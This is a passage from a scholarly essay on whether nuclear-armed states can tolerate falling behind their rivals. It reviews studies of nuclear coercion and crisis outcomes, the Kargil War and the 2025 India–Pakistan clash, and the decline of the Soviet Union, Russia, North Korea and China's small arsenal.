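A critic can answer Jervis that these officials were not deciding whether to start a war. Brown was talking about what the Soviets might believe, the concern that leads states to hedge. Laird's standard could have mattered to allies comparing the superpowers, whether or not it measured anything useful in wartime. The memorandum was secret, so its drafters were not writing to impress allies or voters and presumably meant what they wrote. None of this shows that the advantage these officials wanted was worth having. Historians would still need to show that it changed how Soviet leaders or American allies behaved, and that the change justified the effort and expense.

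Policy also changed with the people in charge. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, continued work on MIRVs and accuracy but rejected more competitive programmes and came to favour the kind of arms control that revolution theorists recommended. Green suspects that his own theory only partly explains those years. McNamara chose more restraint in much the same rivalry, which suggests that leaders' beliefs mattered as well as their circumstances.

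The evidence against domestic pressure as the main cause is therefore fairly strong, at least for the 1970s. It is still unclear whether the main cause was strategy or error, and that question matters more to a state deciding whether it can tolerate falling behind.

### Whether conduct can refute advice

Sagan objects that Green tests the theory against the wrong facts. Waltz complained of decades of "fuzzy thinking in high places" about deterrence, and Glaser has always presented his views as advice, not a description of official thinking. Sagan would ask instead whether the American pursuit of counterforce made accidental war more likely by giving each side more reason to fear a surprise attack. Since no nuclear war followed, scholars would have to answer that by studying false alarms, crises and near misses.

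Green answers that advice also implies predictions. Anyone who calls a policy correct is claiming that there was no rational alternative and that leaders must have rejected it for some irrational reason. Green believes he has supplied a rational alternative and ruled out the most common irrational explanation.

He is right that his evidence makes the theory less credible as advice. If leaders with access to secret intelligence repeatedly gave sensible reasons for competing, an outsider should be less sure that they were wrong. But leaders who were not responding to domestic pressure could still have misjudged, and Jervis had long attributed much of American policy to misjudgement.

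Green's critics also think he gives too little weight to what the theory got right. In the Arms Control Association's review, *The Revolution That Failed*, the reviewer finds it odd that he treats the peaceful end of the Cold War as secondary, which lets him call the theory a failure. Green acknowledges the peace but notes that bipolarity or growing economic ties might also explain it. The arms race is easier to use as a test, because revolution theorists predicted that rational states would have no reason for one.

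### How unusual the United States was

Avey replies that the critics rely heavily on American behaviour, and that the United States is not a typical nuclear power. No other state has promised nuclear protection to so many allies or worked so hard to stop others from getting the bomb. Only the Soviet Union, and later Russia, built forces of similar size and scope. Britain and France have acted much more as revolution theorists would expect, even while modernising their weapons. Gavin, one of the critics, wrote that deterrence theory explains the nuclear policies of other states far better than it explains America's.

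China also kept a small force for decades. When Avey was writing in 2023, China was expanding that force rapidly, but still seemed to be aiming for assured retaliation and adding weapons to make it more certain.

The United States homeland is also safer from conventional attack than that of any other nuclear-armed state. If fear of conquest were the main reason to compete, the United States should have competed less than the others. Its behaviour makes more sense if it was trying to protect distant allies and its influence abroad, which fits the critics' account of its motives. This also suggests that a state with narrower aims could compete much less.

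Whether other states will copy the United States depends on why its aims were so broad, and Avey considers several explanations. Any state that dominates its region may try to remove the one remaining danger to its survival, in which case a stronger China might do the same. But American ambition may instead have come from a determination to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, or from a liberal tradition that makes Americans feel unsafe in an illiberal world. Other states would then have less reason to act as the United States did.

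China's decades of restraint are the best support for Avey's reply, because China had no ally to protect it after its break with the Soviet Union. Britain and France are weaker evidence, since they could keep small arsenals partly because the large American arsenal helped to protect them.

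## Whether a stronger state can coerce a nuclear-armed rival

Even if nobody can conquer a nuclear-armed state, a stronger rival might frighten it into giving up an ally, a base or a disputed province. The bargaining model does not determine the terms of such a settlement, because they depend on which side convinces the other that it will not give way. Scholars have since looked for an answer in past threats and crises.

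### Competition in risk-taking

A government can deliberately use Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". It can put forces on alert or send its ships towards an enemy's, which makes an unintended war more likely. Both sides face the added danger, and the one less willing to bear it backs down. Schelling called this a competition in risk-taking.

Suppose that each day of a crisis carries a 0.5 per cent chance that an accident or misjudgement will start a nuclear war. The total risk reaches about 5 per cent after ten days and 14 per cent after thirty. The outcome then depends on resolve rather than power, because a government that will accept only a 5 per cent risk has to back down about twenty days before one that will accept 14 per cent, however many tanks or factories it has.

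Conventional strength can still affect which side has to take the most dangerous step. In October 1962 the US Navy's blockade of Cuba left Moscow to choose between turning its ships back and forcing a way through. With a stronger navy in the Caribbean, Moscow might have made the Americans choose instead. A state that falls behind in conventional arms may more often have to either give way or escalate, even if it cares about a dispute as much as ever.

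A rival's resolve is also hard to judge. *Just Like Yesterday?* cites the superpower crises of 1958 to 1962, in which each side may have believed that it cared more and expected the other to retreat. Jervis expects the defender to prevail, but this is of little help when both sides think they are defending something.

### What happened when nuclear powers made threats

*Standoffs*, a chapter of Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's 2017 book on nuclear coercion, examines 210 occasions between 1918 and 2001 on which states demanded a change in the status quo under threat of force. It counts a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to fight. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 per cent of the time and others 32 per cent. The difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for conventional power, the stakes and other factors,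 and having more warheads did not help challengers either.

They attribute this to the weapons' limited usefulness. A nuclear attack cannot rescue hostages, and it may destroy the territory that the attacker wants. It would also bring a severe international backlash, and a challenger's survival is rarely at stake. Nuclear-armed challengers also did not seem more willing to take risks. They made shows of force in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 74 per cent for other challengers.

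Most of the targets had no nuclear weapons, so these averages are only indirect evidence about nuclear-armed targets. Just seven of the listed threats were by one nuclear power against another.

| Year | Challenger | Target | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Soviet Union | Britain | Withdraw from the Suez Canal region | Success |
| 1962 | United States | Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Success |
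| 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Withdraw from Zhenbao Island | Failure |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Join talks on the disputed border | Failure, but China complied after minor fighting |
| 1970 | United States | Soviet Union | Stop building a submarine base in Cuba | Success |
| 1979 | Soviet Union | China | Withdraw from Vietnam | Failure |
| 2001 | India | Pakistan | Suppress terrorist organisations | Failure |

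Three of the seven threats succeeded, a higher rate than for threats in general, although recoding one success as a failure would lower it from 43 to 29 per cent. All three successful demands concerned forces or bases abroad, and none required the target to surrender part of its homeland or replace its government. Nuclear weapons may also have contributed little to these successes. The United States was putting heavy financial pressure on Britain in 1956, and in 1962 Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

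The Sino-Soviet border crisis of 1969 is the most worrying case for a weaker nuclear state. China had tested its first bomb only five years earlier, and a Soviet strike might have destroyed its small arsenal. Sechser and Fuhrmann count the Soviet demand for talks as a failure because fighting came first, but elsewhere in their book they call Soviet nuclear coercion in the crisis "apparently successful". But China only agreed to negotiate, a much smaller concession than giving up the disputed land.

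### Whether superiority wins crises

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the nuclear balance. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), he argued that a state with a larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war and will therefore run more risk. He tested this on 26 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents in crises between 1946 and 2001, counting each pair once from each side for a total of 52 observations. He found that the side with more warheads was more likely to win. In a later version, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes* (2018), he reported that states with the larger arsenal were over ten times more likely than their opponents to achieve their basic goals.

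*Survivability not Superiority* (Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev 2013), an unpublished draft, reworked Kroenig's 2013 analysis. If one side wins a crisis, the other does not, so the observations for the two sides are not independent. Kroenig had tried to correct for this, but a coding error grouped his data into 17 clusters instead of 26 and made the result look too certain. With the error fixed and a better adjustment for small samples, the p-value (the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if superiority had no effect) rose from about 0.3 per cent to 7 per cent.

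They also disputed several cases. Kroenig included France in the Berlin crisis of 1961, although it had no usable arsenal until 1964. He treated a hostage rescue in the Congo as a Soviet-American crisis, although the United States only helped Belgian troops with the rescue. He also counted the 1969 Sino-Soviet border clash as a Soviet victory, although Chinese troops stayed on Zhenbao afterwards. If readers gave the full set of proposed corrections as little as about a 5 per cent chance of being right, the effect of superiority was no longer statistically significant by a fairly lenient standard.

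In Kroenig's data, the side with more warheads also had stronger conventional forces in every crisis except those over the wars in Angola and Afghanistan. The data therefore can't reliably separate the effect of a larger arsenal from that of a larger army or economy.

One association held up under most of the changes Higgins and colleagues made: states with an assured second strike did better in crises than states without one. Revolution theorists would expect this, and it suggests that a government worried about coercion should protect its warheads before adding more. However, the researchers warn that the dataset is too small to support any firm conclusions.

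On the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig raised his own objections to Sechser and Fuhrmann's work, calling their collection of threats new and untested. He was particularly suspicious because conventional strength and the stakes did not predict which threats would succeed. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* that his own study had found the same thing. They added that leaders of weak states often have good reasons to defy a powerful state, such as building a reputation for toughness or winning support at home.

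A reanalysis of the same collection, described in Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence*, accepted that having nuclear weapons made no measurable difference to a challenger's success, but concluded that the balance between the two sides' arsenals did matter. Since 1945, challengers without nuclear weapons had succeeded in 16 of 69 attempts, or about 23 per cent. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, accuse supporters of superiority of trying to extract concessions with weapons suited to preventing an attack. They point out that Kennedy saw little use in his nuclear advantage at the most dangerous moment of the Cuban crisis.

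### War between nuclear powers

Researchers have also studied whether nuclear-armed states fight each other less, without examining who wins. The political scientist Robert Rauchhaus published the most striking estimate in 2009. He compared pairs of states year by year, and his model implied that two nuclear powers were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. Bell and Miller (2013), in *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation shows the critical necessity of reviewing accepted scientific results*, traced the size of this figure to a computational error.

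Bell and Miller's full reanalysis, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), found that two nuclear powers were not significantly less likely to fight a war than other pairs of states, and neither more nor less prone to minor clashes. When only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons, minor clashes were more common but wars were not. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) challenged this last result, arguing that Bell and Miller had pooled pairs that differed too much to compare, and that other methods gave robust evidence that nuclear weapons deter but not that they encourage aggression.

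Failing to find a significant effect does not show that nuclear weapons have no effect. Suppose each similar pair of states without nuclear weapons has a 1 in 1,000 chance of war each year. A thousand years of observations, totalled across all pairs, would still contain no war about 37 per cent of the time. Nuclear powers have had so few years of serious rivalry with each other that even complete peace would be hard to distinguish from luck.

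### Why the studies disagree

Researchers have few crises to study, and not all of them are independent of one another. Sechser and Fuhrmann count ten successful threats by nuclear powers, but these come from only seven episodes. The joint demand that the United States, Britain and France made of the Bosnian Serbs counts as three threats, and Moscow's threats against Britain and France over Suez count as two.

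Scholars also see only the disputes that lead to a threat. Imagine a hundred disputes in which a strong state wants something from a weaker one. In sixty, the weaker state gives way as soon as it learns what its rival wants. The other forty lead to open threats, and ten of those succeed. Scholars who counted only the threats would find a success rate of 25 per cent, though the strong state got its way in 70 per cent of the disputes. The recorded rate can also overstate how often strong states get their way, if they never make demands that they expect a nuclear power to refuse.

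Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for this kind of bias. If nuclear powers chose harder fights, a larger share of their demands should have been over territory or leadership, but the share was 51 per cent for nuclear powers and 72 per cent for other states. A model that estimated both whether a threat would occur and whether it would succeed gave much the same results. These checks are reassuring, but statistical models can't account for concessions that nobody recorded.

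Nuclear crises may also differ too much for an average to be informative. Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald's *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that they work in several ways. Superiority could matter in a crisis where one side might strike first and be irrelevant where neither would, so a study's result would depend on which crises it included. Crises between rivals who both have secure forces are of the second kind, which weakens the case for applying Kroenig's average to them.

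### The stability-instability paradox

The political scientist Glenn Snyder usually gets credit for the idea that nuclear stalemate makes smaller conflicts safer to start. He thought stalemate might even make governments less reluctant to use a few nuclear weapons. Officials had already considered the danger of small wars. According to *Just Like Yesterday?*, Eisenhower told his advisers in May 1958 that someone had compared mutual deterrence to an umbrella under which small wars could be fought, but he was sceptical.

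A state that falls behind has reason to worry about border wars, even if its warheads rule out an invasion of its heartland, because it would face a stronger army and its main protection would be the possibility of escalation. Using a formal model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Trager (2024) found that conventional war becomes far less likely when at least one side has an incentive to launch a nuclear first strike. If so, securing both arsenals would make nuclear war less likely but remove one reason to avoid smaller wars.

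Rivals can also fight indirectly, through others. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, suggest that earlier studies gave mixed results because they overlooked indirect conflict. When Atwell and Logan added it to the data, pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to engage in it. Nuclear weapons may therefore have shifted some fighting into indirect conflict instead of ending it.

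### The Kargil War

The standard dataset includes only one war between nuclear powers, which India and Pakistan fought in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. During the winter, Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain posts that Indian troops had left because of the cold. The posts were on India's side of the Line of Control, the military boundary that divides Kashmir. Holding them let the Pakistanis shell the road that supplied Indian forces farther north.

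Pakistan, the weaker state, risked an Indian offensive in the plains, where its main cities lie, but its planners seem to have given little thought to a wider war. India had to choose between giving up the heights and attacking uphill with heavy losses, and it knew that widening the war might lead Pakistan to use nuclear weapons.

Both governments had reason to think they could control the fighting. *Just Like Yesterday?* reports Bell and Macdonald's explanation that the battlefield was remote, India kept tight control of its nuclear weapons, and the two sides had clear red lines and ways to communicate. India brought in artillery and combat aircraft but forbade its pilots to cross the Line of Control. It also did not open a second front, although it had crossed the international border in 1965 in response to Pakistani attacks in Kashmir. India held back partly because it feared that Pakistani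 officers with authority over nuclear weapons might use them if the war spread.

By July, India had recaptured important peaks, and Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, agreed in Washington to withdraw. Diplomatic isolation and defeat on the ground probably influenced him more than India's nuclear weapons did.

Kargil fits the paradox in some respects. Bell argues that Pakistan's nuclear posture emboldened it to start the war, and the danger of escalation then limited India's reply. But neither country had a well-tested second-strike force in 1999, so the war is poor evidence that secure arsenals in particular make limited wars safe to start. It does suggest that a weaker state can use nuclear weapons to restrict where its rival fights, although they did not help Pakistan keep the territory it had seized.

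### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India later became more willing to strike Pakistan itself. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May Indian forces attacked nine sites they described as militant camps, including some in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Pakistan claimed to have shot down five Indian fighters, and India later acknowledged losing some aircraft.

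India described its first strikes as limited and said it had avoided Pakistani military facilities. But by 10 May, a few days later, the two sides were attacking each other's air bases, and India had hit Nur Khan, near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. A ceasefire began the same day. Neither army had launched a ground invasion.

Pakistan's nuclear arsenal did not deter Indian air and missile attacks on its heartland, but it may have helped keep the Indian army out. Pakistan's conventional forces let it respond to the attacks without using nuclear weapons. A state that could only surrender or launch a nuclear strike would have been in a much worse position.

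India used economic pressure too. The day after the Pahalgam killings, it suspended the treaty that divides the waters of the Indus river system, on which Pakistani farming depends. Pakistan replied that it would treat any attempt to stop or divert its share as an act of war. A nuclear threat over the suspension alone would be hard to believe, but it might be credible if Pakistan's water supply were failing.

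### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, attacked bombers that are part of Russia's nuclear force. Its security service smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and launched them at several air bases, one in Siberia. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit about twenty and destroyed about ten. Russia was using the bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, but they can also carry nuclear ones.

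In 2023, Avey argued in *Just Like Yesterday?* that a state without nuclear weapons must avoid threatening its opponent's arsenal, because that could cause escalation. Russia's November 2024 doctrine also listed attacks that would disrupt a nuclear response as possible grounds for using nuclear weapons. Russia nevertheless answered the raid with conventional missiles and drones. The raid had left its silos, mobile launchers and submarines untouched, so it could still retaliate against any nuclear attack. A state whose only nuclear forces were bombers might have reacted very differently.

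### Which demands a nuclear-armed state can refuse

A nuclear-armed state can most easily refuse demands for a large part of its homeland or a change of government. No nuclear power in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data gave in to such a demand from another nuclear power, but hardly any faced one. Support for the claim therefore comes mostly from the logic of deterrence and from the caution of stronger states such as India.

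Positions abroad are less secure. Britain left Suez, and the Soviet Union gave up its missiles and then its submarine base in Cuba. Neither state's survival was at stake, so a threat of nuclear war to prevent these retreats would have been hard to believe. A state that has fallen behind should expect to lose some such contests, especially where its rival has stronger local forces.

A weaker nuclear-armed state must still put up with sanctions, proxy wars, sabotage and perhaps limited air strikes, none of which is worth a nuclear war. The threat of escalation partly limits this pressure, but the limit is uncertain and each side has reason to test it. Conventional forces let a state respond in kind. If it lets those forces decline because its warheads make it feel safe, it will have to tolerate more pressure or threaten nuclear war over smaller stakes.

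## What happened to nuclear-armed states that fell behind

A state falls behind over decades, much longer than the days or weeks of a crisis, and it can lose ground without anyone threatening it. The Soviet Union, post-Soviet Russia, North Korea and China have each spent long periods well behind a stronger rival while holding nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union is the hardest case for the nuclear revolution argument because it collapsed despite having one of the world's two largest arsenals.

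### The Soviet lag in computing

Soviet scientists understood computers well enough, but their institutions made poor use of them. Leese (2023), in *The Cold War Computer Arms Race*, describes how party leaders after the Second World War condemned cybernetics, then the name for computer science, as a capitalist plot, while the armed forces pursued it in secret. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, head of a Ministry of Defence computing centre, proposed that the military share its computers with civilian economic planners over a national network. The military rejected the idea and removed him from his post, and he lost his party membership. The armed forces later built three unconnected early-warning networks for air defence, missile defence and space surveillance.

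In 1970 the Soviet state planning committee ordered a 260 per cent increase in computer production over five years. Soviet factories could not manage this, and their main model, the Ryad, was already a copy of the American IBM/360. The government decided to buy Western computers while relations were good, and to steal the technology if sales stopped. It then gave up most of its own development. This was cheaper for a while, but it tied Soviet industry to American standards and left it dependent on machines that the United States and its allies could embargo.

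The gap was much wider in personal computers. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) report in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that the Soviet Union produced 51,000 in 1987, while the United States produced 8,668,000, about 170 times as many.

Soviet weapons had not fallen so far behind. In a study reported in 1988, the Pentagon warned that the Soviets were rapidly closing the quality gap with bought or stolen technology, but still rated the United States equal or better in 25 of 31 major weapons systems (*Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says*, Los Angeles Times). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Red vs. Blue* (1988) likewise described the Soviet Union as catching up in many military technologies but well behind in computers, on which all the others depended. The Soviet problem therefore lay mainly in the next generation of weapons.

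### Marshal Ogarkov's warnings

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who became chief of the Soviet General Staff in 1977, saw early that the Soviet Union was falling behind. In 1983 he spoke with Leslie Gelb, an American journalist and former official, who described the conversation nine years later. In Gelb's account, which Leese quotes, Ogarkov said that numbers of troops and weapons meant little because modern military power depended on technology, and technology depended on computers. American children played with computers before they started school, he said, while some offices in the Soviet Defence Ministry had none. The government could not let ordinary people have them, for reasons he thought Gelb would understand. Ogarkov believed that catching up would take an economic revolution, and he wondered whether that was possible without a political one.

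RealClearWorld's *Reagan's Cold War Victory a Myth* (2011), a later first-person account of the conversation, quotes Ogarkov as saying, "The Cold War is over, and you have won." Both versions rely on a listener's memory of remarks that were mostly off the record, so the wording may not be exact.

Ogarkov's published writings are better evidence of what he thought. FitzGerald (1987) shows in *Marshal Ogarkov and the New Revolution in Soviet Military Affairs* that Ogarkov fully accepted nuclear stalemate. He wrote in 1983 that a defender would always keep enough weapons to inflict unacceptable damage, so "only suicides" could gamble on a nuclear first strike. But he also warned that new conventional weapons were becoming almost as effective as weapons of mass destruction.

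Accepting nuclear stalemate gave Ogarkov more reason to worry about falling behind in conventional technology. FitzGerald argues that Soviet officers had come to expect a war in Europe that both sides would fight with accurate conventional weapons, without attacking the superpowers' own territory or nuclear forces. Each side's nuclear forces would deter the other from using its own. The side with better sensors, computers and guided missiles would then have a large advantage. Ogarkov thought it impossible to limit a nuclear war once it had begun, but he wrote only that a conventional war "could" become nuclear. Jervis would answer that even a modest chance of escalation should discourage such a war.

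Some Soviet officers saw a danger to their nuclear deterrent. One general wrote in 1984 that NATO planned to use its new conventional weapons against Soviet nuclear missiles as well as airfields and command posts. If he was right, a lag in electronics could eventually have weakened the Soviet second strike. However, FitzGerald cautions that Soviet authors often described American plans to discuss Soviet ones.

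In September 1984 the government announced Ogarkov's transfer to other duties. Many Western analysts thought he lost his post because of his demands for new technology, but FitzGerald found no sign of disagreement within the Soviet military over those demands. Other senior officers were making the same argument in print.

The larger obstacle was money. General Makhmut Gareev, a deputy chief of the General Staff, later recalled a plan for a great leap in microelectronics, modelled on the earlier effort to build nuclear weapons. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that the Soviet Union had last made an effort on that scale in the 1950s, when its economy was growing faster than ever, but by the 1980s growth had nearly stopped.

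### The cost of keeping up

Soviet growth began to slow around 1960 and fell sharply after the mid-1970s. The CIA estimated that the Soviet economy peaked at 57 per cent of the size of the American economy in 1970, and many economists think even that is far too high. At that size, a state has to spend about 1.75 times as large a share of its income as its rival does to match the rival's military budget. By the early 1980s the armed forces were taking 15 to 20 per cent of Soviet output.

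The Soviet Union also had to pay for its allies. It sent Eastern Europe energy and raw materials that were becoming more expensive to extract, in exchange for goods so poor that few others would have bought them. Foreign aid took up roughly another 2 per cent of Soviet output.

These costs began to limit Soviet policy before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. When the Solidarity movement challenged Poland's communist government in 1980 and 1981, Soviet leaders privately ruled out sending troops. According to a KGB veteran, the agency's head, Yuri Andropov, said the country had used up its quota of foreign interventions.

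In the ten years before Gorbachev took office in 1985, the American economy grew about 1 percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. He responded at first by competing harder. He planned higher military spending, escalated the war in Afghanistan and agreed to send more arms to allies in the developing world. He apparently expected faster growth to pay for all this, but it never came, as the following figures from Brooks and Wohlforth show.

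| Soviet economy | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output (per cent) | 4.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | −12 |
| Budget deficit (per cent of output) | 2.4 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 11 | 14 |
| Internal debt (per cent of output) | 20 | 22 | 36 | 43 | 55 |

The good figure for 1986 came from a good harvest. Gorbachev turned to large one-sided concessions only in 1988, when he could see that his first policy had failed. That December he announced at the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million troops. The Politburo considered publishing the true cost of defence to win support for the cuts at home, but Gorbachev refused. He thought the cuts would look absurdly small if people knew the real figure.

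### Whether nuclear weapons made the retreat affordable

The Soviet Union had kept large armies in Eastern Europe partly because Germany had invaded it through that region. The political scientists Daniel Deudney and G. John Ikenberry argue in *Pushing and pulling* (2011) that nuclear weapons had freed it from fear of another invasion. They add that most neighboring states were no longer aggressive, and that parity with the West had made it feel even safer. On this view, Gorbachev could give up territory and allies because he did not need them to protect the homeland, as Waltz's argument about territory implies. Kenneth Oye, another political scientist, similarly argued in the 1990s that the nuclear peace gave Soviet leaders room to reform.

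Gorbachev himself reasoned this way, at least when arguing for smaller budgets. According to the National Security Archive's *Gorbachev and the Military*, an American intelligence assessment from October 1987, he told his colleagues that existing Soviet forces were enough to deter aggression in the near term and did not have to match the West's in every category, an idea he called "reasonable sufficiency". The assessment adds that heavy investment in arms factories before 1985 had already paid for most of the weapons the military expected through 1989, which made his case easier to accept.

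Brooks and Wohlforth think economic decline forced the Soviet retreat. They observe that nothing important about nuclear weapons changed in the 1980s, so the weapons cannot explain why the retreat came then and not ten years earlier. The timing fits the economic figures much better. Hardliners who disliked Gorbachev's ideas saw the same problems and mostly went along with his foreign policy. The main rival economic plans, from conservatives and from market reformers, would have cut the costs of empire even more.

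They also explain why the Soviet Union did not shut itself off and pour more resources into technology, as Russia had traditionally done when it fell behind. Developing advanced technology had become so expensive that Western and Japanese firms were sharing the cost through alliances and spreading production across many countries. These arrangements were most common in militarily important fields such as computing, microelectronics and aerospace. The Soviet Union had no part in them and could not expect Western governments to lift trade restrictions while the Cold War continued. In December 1987 Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, Ogarkov's successor, told the American Secretary of State that his country was in trouble and could not go on in isolation. He said this was why it had accepted such a "lopsided" treaty on medium-range missiles.

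The two explanations are compatible. A condition that has existed for years can make a choice safe without being the reason anyone makes it. Brooks and Wohlforth concede in a footnote that nuclear weapons gave the Soviet Union a margin of safety, which made retreat "easier for many to swallow". It is still disputed whether a Soviet Union without nuclear weapons would have retreated anyway. Before 1914, Britain reduced its commitments and sought better relations with its rivals without having nuclear weapons, after growing about 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly than Germany. But in 1914 the prospect of decline helped push German leaders towards war, and the Soviet Union had much more to lose than Britain did. Nuclear weapons may have mattered most by making it pointless to gamble on war as Germany had.

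The evidence also counts against the idea that a secure arsenal lets leaders ignore relative decline. In October 1986 Gorbachev warned the Politburo that another round of the arms race would be beyond Soviet means and that they would lose it, because "we are already at the limit of our capabilities". Not everyone in Moscow assumed that the nuclear stalemate would last. Zubok's *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* describes how the General Staff and its allies in the foreign ministry focused on President Reagan's plan for missile defences in space, which they thought endangered strategic parity.

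A revolution theorist could reply that the Soviet Union exhausted itself by ignoring the theory. It could have kept a smaller nuclear force, stopped trying to match the West, and invested the savings. That argument is plausible for some of the spending, but the Soviet position in Eastern Europe depended on conventional armies and subsidies, and nuclear weapons could not replace either. A Soviet government that followed the advice in 1970 might have lost its allies sooner.

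### The loss of the alliance and of the state

Nobody invaded the Soviet Union or threatened to. American leaders did not use its weakness to demand territory, even in 1990 and 1991, when its economy was shrinking by more than 10% a year. This supports Jervis on conquest, but less strongly than it appears to, because there is little sign that any Western government would have wanted to invade a Soviet Union without nuclear weapons either.

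Coercion is harder to judge. In 1990 Gorbachev agreed that a reunited Germany could belong to NATO, although Germany had killed more Soviet citizens than any other enemy and hundreds of thousands of Soviet troops were still there. West Germany offered about 15 billion marks in aid and credit, mostly to help pay for moving the troops home. Moscow accepted this bargain because it badly needed the money, not because it was surrendering to a military threat. Wohlforth argues elsewhere that appeasing the stronger superpower was the best response to decline that standard realist theories would have predicted.

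The Soviet loss of influence was almost total. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989, and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance, disbanded in 1991. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, Gorbachev and his advisers had at first expected both NATO and the Warsaw Pact to dissolve, leaving the Soviet Union as one of two superpowers in a less divided world. The nuclear revolution argument allows for such losses, but the Soviet case shows how much a state can lose while remaining safe from attack.

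The Soviet Union broke up into fifteen countries in December 1991, and Russia, the largest, had only about half of the Soviet population. A government cannot use nuclear weapons to stop its provinces from leaving or to make its citizens loyal. Jervis's argument concerns threats from other states, so a collapse from within does not refute it.

The Soviet collapse still bears on whether falling behind is tolerable, because the country's relative decline helped cause it. The cost of competing left less money for everything else, and comparisons with Western living standards discredited the system among its own elite. The CIA's *At Cold War's End* adds that the fall of communism in Eastern Europe sped up its fall in the Soviet Union. So losing influence abroad can weaken a government's hold at home, even without an invasion. But decline alone was not enough to cause the collapse. North Korea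 has been far poorer for decades and has not broken up. In the Soviet Union, Gorbachev's reforms also loosened the government's control just as the economy was failing, and hardliners discredited themselves with a failed coup in August 1991.

### Russia since 1991

Russia inherited the Soviet arsenal and a failing economy. Its output fell by roughly 40 per cent between 1991 and 1998. Its nuclear forces shrank and aged so much that Lieber and Press later questioned whether those forces could survive an American first strike, but the United States never came close to attempting one.

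Russia could do little about events beyond its borders. NATO bombed Serbia, a country friendly to Moscow, for 78 days in 1999 despite Russian objections. The alliance grew from 16 members in 1991 to 32 in 2024, taking in every former Soviet ally in Eastern Europe and three former Soviet republics. None of these steps was an attack on Russia, and no Russian leader could credibly have threatened nuclear war to keep Poland or Estonia from joining.

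Russia eventually used force to keep Ukraine from leaving its sphere of influence. When it invaded in February 2022, President Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in history, a threat that *Just Like Yesterday?* quotes. Western governments armed Ukraine and froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves but kept their own armies out. President Biden said a direct clash between NATO and Russia would mean a third world war. Russia's nuclear arsenal thus protected it from intervention by an alliance with a far larger economy and stronger conventional forces. The arsenal also made the invasion less risky for Russia, which had not found its loss of influence tolerable.

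In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region and, by their own count, seized more than 1,000 square kilometres. Russia used conventional forces to drive most of them out, which took until the following spring. Its nuclear weapons therefore did not prevent a non-nuclear state from occupying part of its territory for months. But the area was less than 0.01 per cent of the country, and its loss did not endanger the government. Ukraine, which had given up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s, had by then lost nearly a fifth of its own land.

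### North Korea

North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006. The Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, estimates that the North's national income is about a sixtieth of the South's, which makes it roughly a thousandth of America's. If security depended on economic power, North Korea would be among the least secure states in the world.

No one has attacked North Korea since it first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and it has refused every demand to disarm. After it tested missiles in 2017 that could reach the United States, the UN Security Council banned most of its exports, which fell by about 86 per cent the next year. In 2019 its leader, Kim Jong Un, offered to close his main nuclear complex in return for sanctions relief, but the talks failed and he kept both the complex and the weapons despite the sanctions.

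It is hard to know how much of this to credit to nuclear weapons, because North Korea had already survived for more than fifty years without them. It has enough artillery near the border to do great damage to Seoul, and China has been its ally since 1961. The case also falls outside nuclear stalemate. It suggests that a poor state with an insecure arsenal can deter attack if it also has other ways to hurt its enemies, but it does not test what a secure second strike would add.

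North Korea had little influence to lose. Its people have borne most of the harm from its isolation, including a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands. The government can tolerate this because it does not depend on their consent. The government of a democracy that fell as far behind would probably change its policy or lose an election, however capable its nuclear forces were.

### China's small arsenal

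China tested its first bomb in October 1964, when its economy was less than a tenth the size of America's at market exchange rates. By the 1980s it had only roughly 200 warheads, while each superpower had more than 20,000. In the mid-1990s only about twenty of its missiles could reach the mainland United States.

In *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010), M. Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros asked why China had accepted such a small and vulnerable nuclear force for so long. They attributed this mainly to its leaders' beliefs. Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping thought that nuclear weapons were useful for deterring nuclear attack and resisting nuclear threats, and that a few were enough. Political turmoil and a shortage of military expertise also slowed the development of China's nuclear strategy. China's leaders thus came closer to following Jervis's advice than the leaders of the superpowers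 did, though their arsenal fell well short of his standard for a secure second strike.

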